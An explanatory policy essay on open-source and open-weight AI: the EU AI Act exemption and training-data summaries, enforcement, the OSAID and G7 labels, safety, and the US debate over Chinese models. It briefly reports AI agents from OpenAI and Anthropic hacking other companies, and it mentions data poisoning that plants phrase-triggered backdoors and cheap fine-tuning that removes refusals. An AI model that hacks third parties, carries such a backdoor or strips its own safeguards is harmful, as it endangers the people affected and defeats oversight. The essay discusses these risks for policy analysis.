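The exemption also turned out to reward open-washing less than the warning suggested. It spares a developer from preparing two sets of documents and, if the developer is based outside the EU, from appointing a representative. It doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so it doesn't help large companies with their most powerful models. Companies already had reasons to call their models open source before the exemption existed, though it may have added to the incentive. Meta called Llama 2 open source in July 2023,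 more than two years before these duties began to apply.

### The training-data summary

The public summary is the main legal safeguard against an open model with entirely secret data, so the template's requirements matter. The European Commission published the template on 24 July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. Developers must identify the web domains they crawled and the crawlers they used, and the template has separate fields for synthetic data. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that developers must publish the summary on their own website and wherever they distribute the model. A developer who refines an existing model describes only the data used to refine it and cites the base model.

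Liesenfeld and Dingemanse predicted intense lobbying over this document. The consultation that informed it drew more than 430 responses, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the template. This confirms that there was interest, but not that companies got what they wanted.

At first, the largest developers mostly ignored the duty. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025), Open Future complained that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models without any meaningful summary. In March 2026, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* still reported no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI that followed the template.

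Many more summaries appeared around 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine. AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 on 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models still missing one. The figure of 46 is preliminary and probably too low, since Alibaba and Moonshot AI, two prominent Chinese developers of open-weight models, appear on neither list.

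AIAL grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. Of the 64 that it had graded by December, only 15 got a B or better for transparency, and none of those came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. Developers of open-weight models were spread across nearly the whole scale, as these examples show, with a closed OpenAI model for comparison:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
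| --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (NVIDIA) | B | C+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | No summary found | No summary found |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, closed) | C+ | D+ |

Apertus and SmolLM are also near the top of the European Open Source AI Index. Developers that already publish a lot about their data tend to write good summaries, but releasing only the weights is not a reliable sign of a good summary. For example, DeepSeek's summary got a lower transparency grade than the one for OpenAI's closed model.

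AIAL found basic faults in August. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, but did not give the version, so nobody could work out which pages the model had learned from. No developer named the websites it had crawled itself. Some used wording such as "may use" when describing filters for illegal content, which leaves open whether they filtered anything. AIAL's grades are a research group's judgement, not a legal finding, but a copyright holder can hardly act on a summary with these gaps. In this respect, the worry about the phrase "sufficiently detailed" has proved justified.

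### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

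Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) put the number of companies in the dozens. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, a weaker source, put it at over 30 and added that the copyright questions went especially to developers that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a summary.

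The most prominent inquiry since then concerns hacking by AI agents, not open source. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies, and that lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches. None of these accounts mentions a fine, or a decision on whether a particular licence qualifies for the exemption, so the Commission's reading of "open source" is still untested.

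Enforcement may also be harder against exempt developers outside the EU. They don't have to appoint a representative within the Union whom the AI Office can contact about a model, though they must still publish the summary. In August, AIAL could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance had published theirs by December, so developers can comply even where they don't have to appoint a representative.

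Developers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and may omit any parts of the summary they cannot supply despite their best efforts. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that companies might present new models as updates of old ones to extend this grace period. The grace period covers every system in the 2024 ranking, so Meta does not yet have to publish a summary for Llama 2 or the original Llama 3.

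## Whether open weights are enough

Under EU law, a model can count as open source even if its developer keeps the training data private. Whether that standard is sensible depends on what people want from an open model. Someone who wants to run a chatbot on their own computer needs much less openness than a scientist who wants to know how training shaped its answers.

### Science and audit

Scientists who have only a model's weights can still examine its internal workings and rerun benchmarks on the same copy they will later use. Users of a closed service can't be sure that the model they tested is the one they are using, because the company may change it.

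Scientists usually need the training data as well as the weights to study how a model learns. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James describes how researchers added new information to the training data of OLMo, one of the most open models in the ranking. They then used copies saved at different points in training to see how the model memorised or forgot the information. Scientists also need the data to check whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training.

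The case for open data is weaker for verifying a model. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on fully transparent models, those with public weights, data and training code. With open-source software, anyone can compile the published code and compare the result, bit by bit, with the program they downloaded. Training a large model costs far more, and two runs with the same code and data produce different weights. Outsiders therefore have no practical way to confirm that a developer's weights came from the data it published. They also can't inspect such a large dataset closely, and a few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off.

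Zingg and colleagues conclude that users of a fully transparent model must still trust its developer. This is a good answer to anyone who expects open data to work like open source code, but it doesn't refute most of the scientific case for open data. Scientists need to repeat a method and see whether they get similar results, and they seldom need identical weights to do so. Open data makes this possible for anyone who can afford all or part of the training.

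Open data may also become more useful for verifying how a model was trained. In attested training, secure hardware signs a record that links the code and data to the resulting weights. So far this has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The public can fully check such a record only if the developer has published the code, data and weights.

Publishing data creates a legal risk because it gives copyright holders proof that a developer used their work, which is hard to get from a company that keeps its data secret. Zingg and colleagues write that this risk has already led developers to publish less. A developer that cooperates with auditors may therefore be easier to sue than one that doesn't, which is a serious obstacle to any voluntary standard that requires open data.

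### Running and adapting a model

Open weights are enough for much everyday use. People can run a model on their own hardware or choose a company to host it, and fine-tune it without sending their data to the developer. But according to Zingg and colleagues, fine-tuning can't raise a model's abilities arbitrarily far beyond what the original training gave it.

Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied what such users mean by openness in *Open AI in the Wild*. They collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They used software to sort the posts by topic, then closely analysed 134 of them, chosen mainly because they had many comments.

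Some members were purists about the term "open source", though they disagreed about what it required. One group wanted everything needed to rebuild a model, including the data. Another thought that the code for running the model was enough, and compared weights to a program's icons, which open-source licences have never required anyone to share. The pragmatists judged a release by what they could do with it. One called the source of a language model "economically useless", since hardly anyone could afford to retrain one.

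Members had practical reasons for preferring local models. One used a model in therapy and needed to protect patients' privacy, and another complained that unannounced changes to a commercial service had broken their work. Local models could cost more or less than commercial ones. One member calculated that processing eight billion tokens cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest commercial service. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself compared with OpenAI's prices.

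These users chose to join a forum about running models locally, so they don't represent everyone who relies on AI. People affected by a model that someone else runs may care more about its data. Even on the forum, disclosure beyond the weights proved useful. One member released a model called WizardVicunaLM with a new training method. Others then donated computing power and used the method to train versions in several sizes, which would have been harder with the weights alone.

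### Competition and concentrated power

In July 2026, more than 200 companies and organisations, including Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights create competition among model developers, cloud providers, chipmakers and application makers, which lowers prices.

Some evidence supports the claim about prices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model trails the closed leader by three points on a widely used index of ability and costs 60% as much. Mozilla also reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many models, so this figure doesn't count customers who buy directly from a closed developer. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, signed the letter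 and advocates for open AI.

Low prices can make openness hard to sustain. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), the Open Source Initiative cites Mozilla's finding that open models account for 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue. It warns that the people who maintain popular models may lack the money to continue.

Widder, West and Whittaker (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, argue that open models are not enough to disperse power. In the version later published in *Nature*, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, they argue that claims about openness often distract from how concentrated the industry is, and wrongly apply ideas from open-source software to AI. A programmer can improve most open-source software on an ordinary computer, but as Lee and colleagues summarise the argument, even a "maximally open" model doesn't democratise research and development,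 because that still takes a data centre's worth of computing power. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* adds that whoever controls common development tools, such as the PyTorch framework, can shape how everyone else builds models. Large companies can also profit from improvements that outsiders make for free.

This is a problem for supporters of both full disclosure and open weights, since a small laboratory given Meta's training data would still have no data centre. Published data and code make it easier to start, but Zingg and colleagues, discussing countries that want their own models, say the greater difficulty is obtaining chips, energy and expertise.

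The two sides are partly talking about different markets. Open weights let customers change hosts and keep using a model that its developer has abandoned, which makes them less dependent on the developer. Open weights are much less help to anyone who wants to build a rival model from scratch. The Open Source Initiative notes that about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads, so a few developers' decisions still affect many users. Some of the letter's signatories, such as Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA, sell the cloud services or chips that open models run on, and would benefit from wider use of these models even if the rest of the industry stayed concentrated.

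### The Open Source AI Definition and its critics

In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative adopted a separate standard for AI, the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). It is meant to guarantee the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. According to the Initiative's summary, a developer must provide the weights, the code for creating the dataset and for building and training the system, and the complete training data. A developer that can't distribute the data may instead provide enough information for others to reproduce it.

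This exception is the most disputed part. Training data often includes copyrighted or private material that developers have no right to pass on. The Initiative argued that accepting only systems trainable on freely distributable data "would relegate Open Source AI to a niche". *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a post on the Initiative's forum, quotes this argument, calls it a straw man and says that critics are asking only for what the software definition has required for decades. juliaferraioli also wanted a stricter rule in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, and Zingg and colleagues consider the looser approach insufficient.

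The critics are right about audits, because nobody can search a description of training data for test questions or stolen text. But a rule that required the data itself would exclude a developer that had shared everything it legally could, such as one that trained a medical model on patients' records. The pragmatists on r/LocalLLaMA think even the present rule requires material that most users will never need.

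The Initiative has also described the exception inconsistently. In its September 2026 post, Steen-James writes that developers release either the data or a detailed account of how they built it, without limiting the second option to data they can't share. A developer that withholds data it could publish might qualify under that wording, though it might not under the stricter one.

Few prominent developers meet even the lenient version. Mozilla reviewed 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the "data recipe" that it says the Initiative's definition requires. That requirement comes from the OSAID. The ten-point definition printed beside the result is the Initiative's older one for software, which has no rule on training data. Mozilla's review also didn't cover every open model. In the introduction to the same publication, its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian,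 praises a Swiss consortium for releasing its model's weights, data and training code, so full disclosure is possible.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse object to drawing any single line between open and closed models. In a reply to juliaferraioli, they wrote that a licence and its definition form "a single pressure point that will be targeted by corporate lobbies", and recommended grades like their own instead. In its *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), OpenUK reports that the OSAID did not gain support, and also thinks measuring each component separately is probably better. But when a law or a contract gives open models special treatment, someone must still decide which grades are good enough, and companies can lobby over that decision too.

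The G7's digital ministers chose a middle course on 29 May 2026. They call openness a spectrum, but divide it into four labels and ask developers to state which components they have released:

| G7 label | Weights and code to run the model | Training code | Training data | Licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Yes | Yes | All of it | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Yes | Yes | All of it, or detailed information about any part that the developer legally or technically can't share | Open source |
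| Open Weights AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Restricts use |

Under these labels, Llama 2 would be only "weights available" because of its licence, although most people call any model with downloadable weights open-weight. The labels are not binding, but they would make open-washing easier to spot, since others could check whether a company's model fits the label it uses.

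The Initiative helped to draft the G7 text. It acknowledges that the ministers' exception for data is narrower than its own (Open Source Initiative, 2026). It is now fairly favourable to open weights. Steen-James agrees with the companies that open weights widen access and help competition, but argues that people can't fully study or change a model without the code and either the data or information about it. The Initiative is also reconsidering how to apply its definition, the OSAID. In October it held the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future, according to its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

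### Safety

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that open-weight models help researchers and groups with few resources. It also warns that developers can't recall these models, that their safeguards are easier to remove and that people can use them where nobody is monitoring.

Zingg and colleagues explain why these problems are hard to fix. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing. Companies that run closed models can also filter answers and block abusive users, but someone running a model at home can leave out these controls. If researchers find a weakness after release, quick retraining may only hide it, and the developer can't make anyone install the new version.

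A flaw in ordinary software mostly endangers the people who run it, so they have a reason to install the repair. But someone who uses a model to harm others has a reason to keep the old version, and the victims are no safer when honest users update their copies.

Supporters of open weights reply that openness helps defenders too. Much of what researchers know about weaknesses in closed models comes from experiments on open ones. The signatories of the July letter concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers have. They add that closed models can also be breached, or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

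The danger a release adds depends on what people could already do without it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* cites research that attributes many harms to how capable and widely available models are, rather than to their openness. This reasoning is fair for a new model that is no more capable than those already available, but it is less reassuring for one that is much more capable. Mozilla estimates that open models take about four months to catch up with closed ones. If so, a single developer that withholds its weights may delay open access to similar capabilities by only a few months, though that could be enough time to repair the weaknesses the model can find.

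A model can make it cheaper or easier for bad actors to do harm. Many members of r/LocalLLaMA saw little risk in misuse, arguing that there will always be bad actors, but that doesn't address this concern.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accuse companies of using safety as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. But the dangers of releasing weights are documented well enough that a company could cite them sincerely. Even the training data can help an attacker, for example by showing which languages a model has had little safety training in. Details of how a developer filters its data can help people slip harmful material past the filter.

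But safety can't easily explain why companies in the openness ranking usually release the weights, the part most open to misuse, and withhold the data. Concern about lawsuits and competitors explains this better. A developer worried mainly about misuse could publish its data and keep control of the weights, but Zingg and colleagues found no notable model released this way. It is harder to prove that a company is using safety as an excuse if it keeps everything closed. Such a company could show good faith by letting independent auditors inspect its data in private.

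### The US debate over restricting open weights

In the United States, the argument in 2026 has mostly been about Chinese models. On 29 July, Senator Tom Cotton, chair of the Senate's intelligence committee, wrote to the Secretary of Commerce that American companies were increasingly relying on them, and he called the recent Chinese progress a sign of "alarming gaps" (Cotton, 2026). Officials also accused Chinese developers of stealing intellectual property through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

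According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the administration had considered several responses. One would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another would have put Chinese developers on the Entity List, effectively cutting off American access without a licence.

Many companies opposed a general ban on open-weight models, including some that compete with them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that both companies wanted regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban with US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says have raised prices.

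In early August, the administration previewed a voluntary, unpublished framework for testing advanced models before release. It covers only closed models, and Axios reports that it expressly may not be read as restricting open models after their release. Officials told companies that the administration might extend it to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

The exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds. Developers can't withdraw an open model if a problem emerges after release, so testing beforehand is more important for open models than for closed ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by NVIDIA and the Little Tech Association. As Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) points out, the exclusion also covers the Chinese models that most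 worry Washington, though a voluntary scheme would probably have had little effect on their developers.

Krikorian's statement that Washington "debated a ban and declined it" may be too final. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, but in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) describes a shift to narrower measures such as bans on government purchases. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

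The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).
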